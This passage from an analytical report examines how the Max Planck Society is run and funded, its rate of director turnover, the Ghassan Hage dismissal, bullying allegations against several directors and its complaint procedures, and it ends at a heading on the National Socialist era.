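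| Average tenure | Posts free each year, out of 300 | Years to replace all directors | Years if only half the vacancies change field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 20 | 15 | 30 |
| 20 years | 15 | 20 | 40 |
| 25 years | 12 | 25 | 50 |
| 30 years | 10 | 30 | 60 |

The society made nine appointments in 2025, fewer than any row of the table implies. One year is weak evidence, because retirements cluster and posts can stay empty during a search. For example, the society founded 18 institutes in eastern Germany in the decade after reunification, and directors who start together tend to retire at around the same time. In 2018 de Knecht reported that many directors were close to pension age.

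The table also leaves out growth and directors who change subject. In alignment research, changes of subject would matter more than retirements, because a new generation of models can make last year's question less important, while an institute with four directors would have a vacancy only about once every five years.

### Whom the search overlooks

The society appoints scientific members for exceptional achievements, which favours people who have already had the time, money and reputation to produce them. For a long time it also relied on its own directors to notice suitable candidates, but in February 2018 it published a worldwide call for directors in major science journals. De Knecht reported that too few researchers were interested in the posts, and that some people blamed the institutes' isolation and their focus on the individual.

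Women held roughly 15 percent of the directors' posts in Zychlinsky's Section in 2018. The Section wanted to reach 20 percent by 2020 but risked missing that target. Zychlinsky called the problem urgent but did not want to "compromise on the excellence of the candidates". He said that the gap between men and women in science opens soon after the doctorate and widens with age, and that the women who qualify get offers from everywhere. Many also have partners who are scientists and need jobs nearby, which are easier to find in Berlin or Munich than in a small town.

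These difficulties are only part of the explanation. The directors who decide what counts as excellence and whom to invite to a symposium are also mostly men. The society has a firmer rule for its advisory boards. It rejects lists of nominees that include no women unless the institute gives a valid reason, and it aims for women to make up at least 30 percent of each board.

Four of the nine directors appointed in 2025 were women, which suggests that the society can find more female candidates than the older figure implied, though nine appointments are too few to establish a trend. Even if women continued to receive four of every nine appointments, their share of directorships would rise slowly. In a group of 100 directors with 15 women and five replacements a year, the number of women would reach about 27 after ten years if men and women left at the same rate, or about 37 if only men left.

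## The legal form and funding of the Max Planck Society

Max Planck directors can choose their colleagues and close departments because no ministry has authority over the society. It is legally a private association, the German constitution guarantees the freedom of its research, and the federal government and the sixteen states fund it jointly. These arrangements block most ways of giving its scientists orders, but none guarantees a particular level of funding.

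### A private association with ministers in its Senate

The Max Planck Society is a registered association, the legal form that German sports clubs and choirs use. Its members adopt its statutes, so a minister cannot restructure it by decree the way she could restructure a laboratory inside her own ministry.

Most of the members are either scientific members, typically directors, or supporting members, people and organisations that pay annual dues. Under the statutes of the Max Planck Society (2020), each has one vote in the General Meeting, which elects most senators to six-year terms. The Senate elects the president by a two-thirds majority, also for six years, and can re-elect the same person once. The president sets the broad direction of scientific policy and chairs the Senate, the Executive Committee and the General Meeting.

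The federal government may nominate two ministers or state secretaries to the Senate, and the states may jointly nominate three ministers. The General Meeting can elect other politicians. The Max Planck Society's *Übersicht über die Zusammensetzung des Senats der Max-Planck-Gesellschaft* (2026) lists 45 senators, excluding honorary senators. Five were politicians in office: the federal research minister, the premier of Saxony, and ministers from Bavaria, Brandenburg and Hamburg. Sixteen, including the society's president, were researchers at its institutes. Most of the others came from companies, universities and public life, among them the head of the metalworkers' union and the president of the Federal Court of Justice.

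The five politicians in the Senate cannot carry a decision on their own. Founding or closing an institute takes a two-thirds majority, so if all 45 senators voted, the politicians would need eleven allies even to block such a decision. Their seats mainly let them learn early what the society plans and argue about it. The Senate also decides which supporting members to admit, so outsiders cannot take over the association simply by joining in large numbers.

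### What the constitution adds

Article 5(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution of 1949, guarantees freedom of research and teaching. It binds parliaments, ministries and courts, and changing it would require a two-thirds majority in both federal chambers. Individual scientists and organisations that conduct research, including private ones, can rely on it in court.

The Federal Constitutional Court extended the guarantee in 1973, in a ruling on a university law in Lower Saxony. It held that the state must support free research with staff, money and suitable forms of organisation, as well as refrain from interfering in it. It also held that professors must have the decisive influence on research and appointments. The ruling came a year after Max Planck researchers demanded a third of the votes, and it gave opponents of such demands at universities a constitutional argument.

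A minister who ordered an institute to suppress a study would therefore probably lose in court. But the constitution does not set the institute's budget, so an institute that hoped for a 3 percent increase and received 1 percent would have little legal basis to sue.

### Two levels of government

The Max Planck Society took over most of its predecessor's staff and institutes, as Balcar and Renn describe, and needed funding for them. In March 1949, two months before the Basic Law came into force, the West German states signed the Königstein Agreement, promising to jointly fund research institutions that were too important or too expensive for a single state. They divided the cost by a formula that weighted tax revenue at two-thirds and population at one-third. German governments still use this formula, known as the "Königstein key", to share many other costs.

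The federal government became a regular funder later. In 1969 parliament added Article 91b to the Basic Law. The article allows, but does not require, the federal government and the states to cooperate in funding research of more than regional importance. They set the details in agreements that they can renegotiate or end.

Joint funding still protects the society because different parties often hold power in the federal government and the states, so a minister who wants to punish an institute has to deal with colleagues who don't want to. Before 1933, industry provided a second source of money, but now that source is another level of the same state. The protection works only while the governments disagree with one another or share a commitment to leaving research alone, so another country could easily copy the legal form but would find it hard to reproduce the protection. Hungary's government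 cited the German model when it took research institutes from the country's Academy.

### Following the money in 2025

Directors submit budget requests for their institutes, and the Executive Committee combines them into a budget for the whole society. Before cutting one institute's request, the Committee must hear from the head of the institute and, if the head asks, the chair of the relevant Section. This isn't required when it cuts all the institutes' requests equally. The Senate then adopts the budget before the financial year begins.

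The federal and state governments negotiate the size of the grant in the Joint Science Conference, and the parliaments have to approve the money. Under the Pact for Research and Innovation, which now runs to 2030, the governments aim to raise the grant by 3 percent a year. The increase depends on the yearly budget negotiations and on the legislatures providing the money, according to *Information über die Entwicklung des Einzelplans 30* (2025), a report by the Federal Court of Audit (Bundesrechnungshof), which checks federal spending. So far, the research ministry and the states have kept to the target.

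According to the Max Planck Society's accounts, its basic grant rose 2.9 percent in 2025, from €2,127.1 million to €2,187.9 million. The federal government and the states should have paid equal shares outside the plasma physics institute, but the federal government paid €1,115.1 million (54 percent) and the states €940.9 million (46 percent).

According to the auditors, the federal government paid for all the increases under the pact from 2016 to 2020, which pushed its share above the agreed level. Since 2024 the states have been catching up in seven yearly steps, and the normal shares should return in 2030. As a result, the accounts show the states' contribution rising by 5.2 percent in 2025 and the federal one by 1.2 percent. When the auditors asked how much extra the federal government was still paying, the ministry did not tell them.

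The society can use its public funding more freely than a government office could. German budget law normally ties money to a purpose and a year. The Academic Freedom Act of 2012 loosened both rules for the large research organisations, so they can shift money between running costs and investment. They can also carry over part of the grant as "self-managed funds", which count as spent as soon as the government assigns them, even if they are unused at the end of the year. At the end of 2025 the society had €245.0 million in such funds, about 11 percent of its basic grant, up from €197.0 million a year earlier.

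Because unspent money can be carried over, a director whose microscope is delayed does not have to spend the budget on something else in December. In return, the Bundesrechnungshof explained in 2017, research organisations report every year on whether they have reached agreed research policy goals. These reports are meant to replace much of the control that parliament used to have through budget law. The goals are broad, so scientists still choose their subjects.

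### What 3 percent is worth

Consumer prices in Germany rose faster than the grant in 2021, 2022 and 2023. The table is based on the Federal Statistical Office's annual inflation rates and the assumption that the grant grew by exactly 3 percent every year from 2020.

| Year | Inflation | Grant (2020 = 100) | Prices (2020 = 100) | Purchasing power of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3.1% | 103.0 | 103.1 | 99.9 |
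| 2022 | 6.9% | 106.1 | 110.2 | 96.3 |
| 2023 | 5.9% | 109.3 | 116.7 | 93.6 |
| 2024 | 2.2% | 112.6 | 119.3 | 94.4 |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 115.9 | 121.9 | 95.1 |

In 2025, after five years of promised growth, the basic grant bought about 5 percent less than in 2020. It would have had to be about €113 million larger to match its 2020 purchasing power. If inflation stayed at 2 percent from 2026 on, the grant would need a little over five years to catch up, by which time the current pact will have expired.

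Consumer prices are an imperfect measure of research costs. The society spent €1,465.8 million on staff in 2025, so public-sector pay settlements affect its costs more than food prices do. The calculation still shows that a fixed percentage protects the society better from a displeased minister than from inflation.

The pact also makes the society's favourable funding more visible to others. In its 2026 draft budget, the federal government planned €21.3 billion for the research ministry, including €7.5 billion for the organisations covered by the pact. The ministry also had to find €431.1 million in general savings during the year. The Bundesrechnungshof notes that the pressure to save fell mainly on other spending, above all project grants, because neither the research ministry nor the finance ministry had so far touched the research organisations' self-managed funds.

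Under the government's plan, the ministry's budget would shrink to about €21.0 billion by 2029. If the federal contributions under the pact grew by 3 percent a year until then, they would reach about €8.2 billion, and their share of the budget would rise from roughly 35 to 39 percent. University researchers who depend on project grants would have good reason to ask why the cuts always fall on them.

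### What a hostile government could do

A federal research minister who wanted the society to close an institute that studies migration could ask the president, who could refuse. She could also raise the matter in the Senate, but she has one vote there and would need a two-thirds majority. If she ordered the institute to stop its research, or persuaded parliament to pass a law against it, the society could go to court and would probably win.

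Funding is an easier route for her. The basic grant goes to the society as a whole, so she cannot simply remove the migration institute's share. But an ordinary majority in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, can freeze or cut the federal contribution in the next budget. A four-year freeze would leave it about €155 million a year below the level promised in the pact. The states might also hold back money, because they expect the federal government and the states to pay in fixed proportions.

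The government could reclaim self-managed funds, tighten the conditions attached to the grant, or refuse to sign a new pact after 2030. It could also offer new project money for subjects it likes. Each step could have a plausible budgetary reason, which would make it hard to prove in court that the minister was punishing one institute.

The society could not operate for long on its own money. At the end of 2025 it held €383.1 million in long-term securities from private sources, some of which donors had tied to particular purposes. The basic grant comes to about €6 million a day, so the securities would replace it for about nine weeks, even if the society could sell them all and spend the proceeds freely.

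A total cut-off is unlikely, because it would close laboratories in nearly every state and anger their governments. A smaller threat might work better. If the minister signaled that the society's budget increase depended on the migration institute, every other institute would have a reason to want that institute's work to be less conspicuous. Funding the society as a single body makes it hard to target one institute, but it also exposes all of them to the consequences of one institute's unpopular research.

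A hostile state government has less power over the budget, because the federal government and fifteen other states also pay. But it could still withdraw the extra money that some states provide, which came to €22.2 million across the society in 2025, or delay land or planning decisions for a new building. It could also put pressure on the institutes through the universities, which the states regulate and largely fund. The institutes need universities to award doctorates to their young researchers, and many directors also teach there.

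In 2026, German scholars discussed this kind of danger mainly in relation to universities. Niewöhner and Mauch (2026), in *Hochschulen müssen „vor die Lage“ kommen*, call funding the universities' Achilles heel. They argue that heavy reliance on project grants, too few different funders, excessive auditing and restrictive budget rules make universities vulnerable to political attacks.

The Max Planck Society is better off on two of these points, since it depends much less on project grants and can carry money over. It is no better off on the number of funders, and a coalition that controlled both the federal government and most of the states would face few financial obstacles. Niewöhner and Mauch's complaint about auditing conflicts with another German criticism of the society, that nobody supervises it properly.

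### Who supervises the president

In 2024 the Federal Court of Audit criticised the society for having no proper supervisory body and concluded that "the president supervises his own actions," according to *Uncovered* (2025), an investigation by Germany's international broadcaster, DW, into the treatment of junior researchers.

DW worked with the magazine *Der Spiegel*, whose own article led to a court case. According to the Max Planck Society's *Court dismisses SPIEGEL's appeal* (2026), a Munich court found that the magazine made several false factual claims when it criticised the society's complaints procedures. Because that dispute was about complaints, it does not undermine the auditors' point, which anyone can check against the statutes.

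The Max Planck Society's management board consists of the Executive Committee and the secretary general. It answers to the Senate, which elects the committee from among its own members, and those elected keep their Senate seats. In March 2026, ten of the 45 senators belonged to the management board. The president leads the management board and also chairs the Senate. In a large German company, by contrast, a supervisory board appoints and oversees the managers, and nobody may sit on both boards.

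DW does not report a response from the society to the auditors' criticism. The statutes support a partial defence. Most senators are neither managers nor employees of the society, and the Senate can decide not to re-elect a president. Managers and employees are also barred from the Senate's three-person audit committee, which checks the society's accounts, its use of the budget, and its management of risk and compliance, and from a second committee, which decides the president's pay.

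The society's management also includes outsiders. In July 2026 the chair of Deutsche Telekom's supervisory board was a vice-president of the society, and its treasurer chaired the board of the foundation that owns the optics company Zeiss (the Max Planck Society's *Verwaltungsrat der Max-Planck-Gesellschaft zur Förderung der Wissenschaften e.V* (2026)).

Public auditors can examine the institutes too. The state audit office of Baden-Württemberg (Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg) reported on two institutes and a guest house in *Förderung von Forschungseinrichtungen der Max-Planck-Gesellschaft* (2016). The report found room for improvement in how they managed public money, paid performance bonuses to scientists and approved outside jobs. Its findings led to changes in the rules on how the society uses its grants.

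This defence is more convincing about money than about how power is used. An audit committee can discover that a department broke the procurement rules, but it is less suited to judging whether the president was right to back a director against a junior researcher. It also reports to the Senate, which the president chairs. The outside senators could object, but most have demanding jobs elsewhere and depend on the management to prepare their meetings.

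Thomas Sattelberger, a former member of the Bundestag and former state secretary in the research ministry, wants public supervisory bodies that are liable for misconduct. Under the 2020 statutes, members of the society's organs are liable to it only if they act with intent or gross negligence. In *Warum das deutsche Wissenschaftssystem eine so miserable Governance betreibt*, Sattelberger also objects to the president both heading the society and chairing the Senate. He wants the research ministry to commission an independent review of governance across German science, and he wants the review to affect how governments distribute money under the pact.

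The proposal for a review shows how close the two concerns are. If a minister demanded a director's dismissal because she disliked the director's findings, the president would protect research by refusing. The same refusal would look like an abuse of power if the demand came from five doctoral students whom the director had threatened. The president answers to the same Senate in both cases, and a ministry that could cut the society's money over bad governance could also cut it over research it disliked.

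A supervisory board that the president did not chair would address much of the auditors' criticism without giving ministers more votes. It could include judges, scientists from abroad and members elected by the staff. This would reduce the president's power, but the society's independence from the government doesn't depend on the president chairing the body that oversees him.

### The dismissal of Ghassan Hage

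The Lebanese-Australian anthropologist Ghassan Hage joined the Max Planck Institute for Social Anthropology in Halle as a visiting professor in April 2023. On 7 February 2024, the Max Planck Society (2024) announced that it had ended its working relationship with him, in agreement with the institute. The society called him highly acclaimed but said he had shared social media posts expressing views "incompatible with the core values" of the society. It also argued that the freedoms in the Basic Law come with great responsibility.

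The society later said that Hage's posts concerned the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, but Middle East Eye's *War on Gaza* reported that it had sacked him for criticising Israel's assault on Gaza. The article also reported that Hage was not surprised, given what he saw as an anti-Palestinian climate in Germany. Buaras's *German institute dismisses professor for criticising Israel* reported Hage as saying that he could not tolerate being labelled a racist for his opinions.

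The British Society for Middle Eastern Studies (BRISMES), a scholarly association, protested the decision as "an egregious violation of academic freedom and freedom of expression" in its *Letter to Max Planck Society Regarding Professor Ghassan Hage*. Patrick Cramer, the Max Planck Society's president, replied on 7 March that the institute had repeatedly urged Hage over several months to respect its concerns when he posted on social media, and that Hage had disregarded this (Cramer, 2024). Cramer saw no reason to reconsider.

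The Max Planck Society dismissed Hage without notice and, in case that failed, with notice. Hage sued, and on 10 December 2024 the labour court in Halle rejected his claim, according to the society's *Labour Court Halle rejects dismissal claim of Ghassan Hage* (2024). *Zensur durch Andeutung* ("censorship by insinuation", 2024), an observer's account based on notes taken at the nearly five-hour hearing, reports that the court sided with Hage on form but not on substance.

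The ruling supports the society's position in employment law but does not settle whether a research organisation should dismiss a scholar over his political statements. In his letter, Cramer gives an employer's reason, that Hage ignored repeated requests, and does not criticise Hage's research. Hage's defenders can reply that an anthropologist's public comments on a war are hard to separate from his scholarship, and the society can reply that readers may connect such comments with the institute, which then has to answer for them.

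The structure that protects Max Planck research did little for Hage. A Section can veto the removal of a director, but not of a visiting professor. Article 5(3) was less useful to him than it would be to the society in a conflict with a minister, because basic rights bind the state directly. Between a private employer and an employee, German courts usually apply them only indirectly, when they interpret employment law. The private legal form therefore helps to keep ministers out, but it can also make it harder for researchers to enforce their constitutional freedom against the society. Arguably, an association funded mainly by public money should have stricter duties to respect that freedom than an ordinary company.

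The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), a legal organisation in Berlin, advises academics on conflicts like Hage's. Its *Disciplinary action at the workplace* reports that foreign academics at German universities and Max Planck institutes are unsure what they can say, even in private, without endangering their jobs, and that this uncertainty often dates from Hage's dismissal. It adds that German labour law is fundamentally favourable to the free speech of ordinary public-service employees, so some of these academics may be more cautious than the law requires.

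The argument continued in June 2026, when the legal scholar Hannah Franzki published an article on the case and its implications for academic freedom, with a German title that means "Research under Reservation". Its publication was timed to coincide with a presentation on Germany by Irene Khan, the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *New article on academic freedom by Hannha Franzki* (2026).

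## The director's power over staff: misconduct cases and complaint procedures

Ghassan Hage was a well-known scholar when he sued the Max Planck Society. Most people who fall out with a director are younger and have more to lose. Suppose a doctoral researcher from Vietnam works in the animal sleep department. His contract has eight months left, and he needs a year to finish his thesis. The director is his employer and his academic supervisor. She decides whether to extend his contract, whether he keeps his project and where his name appears on papers. His next employer will ask her for a reference. If she lets the contract lapse, he may also lose his right to live in Germany.

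If a doctoral student leaves a director who mistreats him, he will probably have to abandon most of his data and explain to a new supervisor why the old one won't recommend him. If he complains, the investigation may outlast his contract, and in a small department the director can probably guess who complained. Even if the Max Planck Society removes her, he loses his supervisor. Keeping quiet until the thesis is done is often rational, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that a department is healthy.

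PostdocNet, which represents the society's postdocs (researchers on fixed-term contracts after the doctorate), puts their number at about 3,000. Three-quarters come from abroad, half of them from outside the EU, so more than 1,100 postdocs may need a contract to stay in the country.

Doctoral researchers also hesitate to report bad science. PhDnet, the network that represents them, received 2,522 replies to its *Survey on the situation of Doctoral researchers in the Max Planck Society*. Up to 23 percent had witnessed or taken part in scientific misconduct, most often sloppy work or conflicts over authorship, but only 5 percent had ever reported any.

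### Garching and Leipzig, 2018

In February 2018 the magazine *Der Spiegel* quoted anonymous sources who accused a professor at a Bavarian Max Planck institute of bullying. Physics World's *Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics hit by bullying allegations* reports that BuzzFeed News identified her in June as Guinevere Kauffmann, a director at that institute in Garching. Kauffmann told *Nature* that she was "not a racist" and that people had distorted her comments about cultural differences. On the bullying allegations, she said that her generation had worked under very high-pressure supervision, that she realised this had become unacceptable, and that she had changed her behaviour substantially since the complaints.

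The society had known about the complaints since 2016 and had arranged professional coaching for Kauffmann, which continued in 2018. She also apologised to her group and the institute, according to the institute's press officer. In May 2018 the institute sent an anonymous survey to 115 students and postdocs. Of the 61 who replied, 84 percent were satisfied or very satisfied with their supervisors, three people reported bullying and two reported sexual harassment. Martin Stratmann, then the society's president, conceded that the society should have dealt with the 2016 complaints more effectively.

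That summer, BuzzFeed News' *She Is The World's Most Renowned Empathy Researcher* reported allegations by eleven current and former employees of the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences in Leipzig against its director Tania Singer. They described shouting in meetings and hostility towards pregnant colleagues. Five said that Singer punished people who crossed her, for example by taking away their co-authorship. Everyone interviewed said that she heavily pressured staff to produce results that fitted her hypotheses.

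Singer denied the allegations through her lawyer. She said that she had not discriminated against pregnant women, that the claims about authorship were false and that her department also considered publishing results that did not support its hypotheses. She admitted that stress had led to "inadequate emotional communication in problem situations", and the lawyer said she had expressed deep regret during mediation. The society said it had received no formal complaint of scientific misconduct.

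The staff had used a visit by the institute's scientific advisory board in February 2017 to raise their complaints. They met secretly for weeks beforehand and wrote a joint statement. The society says it first learned of the allegations through this review and immediately asked a vice-president to deal with them. Employees told BuzzFeed News that their complaints had almost no consequences and that Singer chose the mediator herself. The society did not answer the question about the mediator. The employees also said they refused to sign an agreement that would have stopped them from speaking spontaneously with journalists.

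Singer took a sabbatical in late 2017. The society planned for her to return in early 2019 with less money and fewer staff, but she resigned as director in December 2018.

The board's visit let the staff raise complaints without going through their director. Singer's lawyer pointed out that reviewers had judged the department's science excellent, but a review of publications would not have revealed the alleged pressure on results.

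### The removal of Nicole Boivin

In October 2021 the Max Planck Society removed Nicole Boivin, an archaeologist, as a director of its institute for the science of human history in Jena. According to the journalist Curry (2021), an internal investigation had found that she bullied junior staff and took credit for other researchers' work. Boivin called her removal "a massive miscarriage of justice".

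The Max Planck Society's *About today's decision by the Berlin Regional Court in the Boivin case* (2021) describes a long investigation by a committee of insiders and outsiders. A standing committee of the Senate endorsed the findings. The society cited massive deficits in Boivin's supervision of staff, particularly young women, and in her handling of a group leader's research project. Boivin initially accepted an arrangement under which she would have remained a scientific member with her own research funds, but then went to court.

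On 6 December 2021 a Berlin court temporarily reinstated Boivin because the society had acted without the Senate's approval, but it did not examine the allegations. The society said it had faced a dilemma because German law gives an employer two weeks to dismiss someone without notice after learning of the grounds, and the Senate was not due to meet until mid-November. The court agreed with Boivin's lawyer that the two weeks began only when the Senate learned of the grounds, which would have allowed the society to wait for the meeting. Boivin's directorship ended in March 2022, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *Prof. Nicole Boivin*.

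The staff disagreed about the case. A former postdoc feared that Boivin's return would expose junior researchers to retaliation. The institute's scientific staff representative thought the investigation lacked transparency and violated basic principles of fairness.

At the time, 54 of the society's 304 directors were women. Curry reported that several women had lost directorships in the past few years, while the society had publicly demoted only one man. More than 145 female scientists wrote to the Senate about the imbalance, but their letter did not address the merits of Boivin's case. The Nobel laureate Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard wrote separately of deep-seated prejudice against women in leadership. A doctoral student at the institute replied that a "wall of established female scientists" would discourage young women from reporting an abusive female director.

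The letter writers and the student may both be right. The society might sanction female directors more readily than male directors for the same behaviour and still be too slow to protect their staff. Testing this would require figures on complaints against male and female directors and their outcomes. In 2025 the society declined to tell DW how many reports of misconduct it had received and how many had led to investigations or disciplinary action.

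### The 2019 staff survey

After the 2018 cases, the society commissioned Fraunhofer, a separate German research organisation, to survey its whole workforce. *Work Culture and Work Atmosphere in the Max Planck Society* (Schraudner, Striebing and Hochfeld, 2019) reports the results of the survey and of forty accompanying interviews. The online survey ran from 13 February to 13 March 2019. Of 23,767 people, 12,349 took part, and 9,078 of the questionnaires were usable, according to Physics World's *Up to half of foreign scientists at Max Planck institutes feel excluded* (2019).

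The questionnaire defined bullying as repeated, persistent negative behaviour against people who have difficulty defending themselves. By that definition, 10.1 percent of respondents said they had been bullied at the society in the previous 12 months, and 17.5 percent said they had been over a longer period. But most respondents rated their immediate superior's leadership as good or very good.

In the survey, 7.5 percent of scientists reported being bullied in the previous year, compared with 11.8 percent of technicians, administrators and other non-scientific staff. Of those affected, 46 percent named their immediate superior and 42 percent named colleagues in their own group, with more than one answer allowed. Bullying at the society is therefore not limited to directors mistreating young scientists.

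The evidence on nationality and bullying is mixed. Among scientists, 11.1 percent of those from other EU countries and 6.3 percent of Germans reported bullying. But the Max Planck Society's *Final results report and measures for the Max Planck-wide survey* (2019) says that self-reported bullying showed no systematic pattern across German, other EU and non-EU staff. DW oversimplified the survey in its summary, which said that non-German employees were significantly more at risk of bullying.

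Only 35 percent of those who had experienced bullying in the past year had reported it, and 30 percent of those who reported it were satisfied with the consequences. This means that about 11 of every 100 people affected reported the bullying and were satisfied with the result. Among those who did not report it, 55 percent expected no consequences, the same share thought reporting would make things worse, and 35 percent feared for their careers.

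These figures probably miss some of the worst cases. Foreign employees and guest scientists were underrepresented, and people who had already left could not take part. The survey also did not ask which institute respondents worked at, so a few very bad departments could go unnoticed in a good overall average.

### The 2025 allegations and the Munich rulings

In March 2025 DW and *Der Spiegel* published an investigation for which reporters interviewed more than 30 scientists and reviewed complaint files, messages and confidential documents. More than half of the scientists said they had experienced or witnessed misconduct by senior scientists, often directors. The reporters did not draw a random sample, so the interviews cannot show how common such misconduct is.

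Gabriel Lando, a former postdoc at the Max Planck Institute for the Physics of Complex Systems in Dresden, alleged that its director Jan-Michael Rost insulted him, shouted at him and banged on the table over several months. Reporters spoke to 20 people who had worked at the institute, and most said they had experienced, witnessed or known of misconduct by Rost. One, under the pseudonym Elias, said that Rost threatened not to extend contracts and had particular leverage over people from outside Europe, who needed a contract for their residency. The Max Planck Society replied on Rost's behalf that he "cannot confirm that he made the statements" Lando reported, and it refused to comment on anonymous allegations.

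The society took *Der Spiegel* to court over its account of the complaint procedures. On 30 May 2025 the Munich I Regional Court issued an injunction against the magazine. On 16 December the Munich Higher Regional Court dismissed the magazine's appeal and upheld an appeal by the society. The Max Planck Society, which won the case, gives this account of the rulings:

- In a case from 2015/16, *Der Spiegel* misrepresented what a witness had done. The witness had refused to comment on the substance of the allegations.
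- In a case from 2020/21, the magazine falsely claimed that a postdoc had reported his allegations to the society's external law firm. He had told the firm neither about the incidents in the article nor which institute he worked at.
- The magazine left out the society's actual response and used other remarks that distorted the context.

*Der Spiegel* corrected its article and accepted the appeal ruling as final in January 2026. According to the society, the courts decided whether the magazine had accurately described the complaints and the society's response. They did not decide whether Rost or anyone else had mistreated staff, and the injunction was against *Der Spiegel*, not DW.

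The rulings weaken the claim that the society ignored these two complaints. The society says it could not investigate the first because the complainant did not consent to a formal procedure, and could not investigate the second because the postdoc did not name his institute. But the rulings also show how easily a procedure can fail when it depends on a frightened person's cooperation. Lando, whose case resembles the second one, asked the law firm for anonymity. DW quotes a reply that first promised him an anonymous process, then said that at some point "persons involved in the conflict have to be named" for an investigation to proceed.

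### Where a complaint can stall

The Max Planck Society's *Reporting misconduct* sets out the current procedure. The doctoral researcher from Vietnam could anonymously contact either an external law firm, known as the lawyers of trust, or the Staff Unit Internal Investigations at the society's headquarters. Only the society can investigate his report, even if he sends it to the law firm.

His report must first pass a check for plausibility, completeness and consistency. He should say what happened, when and where, who did it and which documents support his account. Without such details, the society could damage an innocent person's career. But if only three people attended the meeting he describes, the details will identify him even if he leaves out his name. The society says it takes confidentiality very seriously, although the law may require it to reveal a complainant's identity, for example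 to prosecutors.

The procedure depends on whom the complainant accuses. If the accused is a director, the staff unit investigates centrally, collects documents and statements, and presents its legal assessment to the society's management, which makes the final decision. If the accused is a group leader, the unit normally passes the case to the institute, unless it considers the case especially significant. The institute's directors may have hired that group leader and may depend on the group's results.

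A former doctoral researcher whom DW calls Felix submitted a detailed report to the staff unit in 2022 and later learned that it would go to his institute's managing director. When he asked the unit not to forward the report in that form, it told him that his request had formally ended the procedure. The society declined to discuss the specifics but said it grants anonymity and confidentiality to people who report misconduct.

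Complaints of scientific misconduct follow a different procedure. According to the Max Planck Society's *Scientific misconduct*, if a preliminary enquiry confirms the suspicion but cannot prove it, the case goes to an investigative committee whose permanent chair should come from outside the society. The general procedure for bullying complaints does not require an outside chair, although the society did include outsiders in the Boivin investigation. A complainant whose director bullied him and also took his name off a paper may therefore have to use both procedures.

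Even a successful complaint can leave the complainant worse off. After Boivin's demotion, one doctoral researcher complained of weeks of stress and uncertainty because the society had no concrete solution. Schraudner and colleagues warned that a director's transfer can damage the careers of the people it is meant to protect, and recommended that the society remain responsible for them after their contracts end.

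### Does the model cause the abuse?

Many of the employees who spoke to BuzzFeed News blamed the society's power structure rather than individual directors. The society denied any connection, saying that the Harnack principle describes only how it selects directors. This is hard to reconcile with the society's statement on its website, quoted by BuzzFeed News, that the best scientists may use their resources "responsibly and freely".

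The available surveys do not show that bullying is much more common at Max Planck institutes than at universities. One would expect a large difference if the director model were the main cause. The table combines comparisons that Schraudner and colleagues collected with a 2020 survey cited in Science|Business' *Max Planck bullying scandal highlights vulnerability of young international researchers* (2025).

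| People surveyed | Share reporting bullying | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Max Planck Society staff, 2019 | 10.1% | Previous 12 months |
| Czech university employees, 2013 study | 7.9% | People who called themselves bullied |
| Staff at Oxford, Cambridge and University College London, 2012 | About 20% | At least occasional bullying |
| Workers in general, random samples | 9.3% | People who called themselves bullied |
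| Young researchers in the UK, 2020 | 43% | Bullying or harassment |

The surveys asked different questions, so the table cannot be used to rank the institutions. University staff can also be bullied by students, whom Max Planck employees rarely teach. Still, the figures give no reason to think that bullying is unusually common at the society. Within the society, the rate ranged from 7.6 percent in the chemistry, physics and technology Section to 12.1 percent in the human sciences Section, although directors run departments in both.

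Universities have had similar scandals. At ETH Zurich, doctoral researchers accused an astronomy professor of bullying them for years. They had avoided official complaints because her husband ran the institute. ETH dismissed her in 2019, although its investigating committee had found too little evidence for dismissal and recommended coaching. Her lawyer announced an appeal. At the University of California, Berkeley, many colleagues of an astronomy professor knew about his behaviour towards female students. After investigating allegations of sexual harassment, the university warned him but let him stay. He resigned in 2015, after the allegations became public and 24 fellow astronomy researchers demanded that he leave.

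In both cases the accused professor had power over students' careers, and students had to go through the professor's colleagues or relatives to get help. Director-led institutes concentrate this power further. Schraudner and colleagues found no sign that the institutes' autonomy in itself promotes bullying, but their interviews suggested that directors of isolated departments tend to ignore problems elsewhere because they do not want colleagues interfering in their own departments. The evidence therefore suggests that the model makes a bad director harder to stop, even if it does not make bullying more common.

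### Limits on a director's power

Since 2018, the society has hired the law firm, set up the investigations unit, adopted a code of conduct and introduced round-the-clock counselling. It has also founded an academy for management training and mentoring, and encouraged institutes to run their own surveys. But Science|Business reported in 2025 that some of the institutes with complaints had still not fully implemented the measures. Hjördis Czesnick, who heads Germany's Ombuds Committee for Research Integrity, said that many people report not feeling helped despite the long list of counselling offices.

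PhDnet's *Statement on DW and Der Spiegel Reportage on Power Abuse* (2025) calls for better confidentiality, protection for those affected and accountability that extends to senior leaders. In its own statement that August, PostdocNet (2025) reports that postdocs who complained of bullying were generally dissatisfied with the process. It proposes a joint task force of doctoral researchers, postdocs, group leaders and administrators, and wants outside representatives on the committees that handle reports.

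Boivin's *Open Letter to Minister Stark Watzinger* goes further, pointing to the Netherlands and Sweden, which have government agencies that handle serious misconduct allegations. Such an agency would stop the Max Planck Society from judging its own directors, but the agency would need protection from the research ministry.

Other proposals would reduce a director's power before anyone complains. Schraudner and colleagues recommended wider use of thesis advisory committees, which make a doctoral researcher less dependent on one supervisor. They also wanted the society to publish the number and type of complaints in its annual report. ETH decided after its own scandal to give doctoral researchers more than one supervisor. These measures restrict a director's scientific freedom very little, since she can still choose her department's subjects and methods.

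A second supervisor helps little, however, if the director alone controls the money for contract extensions. The society could guarantee contracts that cover the normal length of a thesis and keep a central fund for people who need to change supervisors. Outside committee members would make a verdict more credible, but a researcher with eight months left on a contract also needs someone other than the accused director who can extend it.

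## How self-governance failed under National Socialism

When Hitler came to power in January 1933, the Kaiser Wilhelm Society was a private association whose directors chose their own subjects, much like the Max Planck Society today. But its funding was mainly public, and since 1920 the national and Prussian governments had held the right to appoint half of its senators, according to Ash's *Ressourcenaustausche* (2015). Over the next twelve years the society drove out more than 100 scientists, accepted statutes written in a ministry and took part in the regime's crimes. For most of that time, its directors remained free to choose what to study.

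### The civil service law of April 1933

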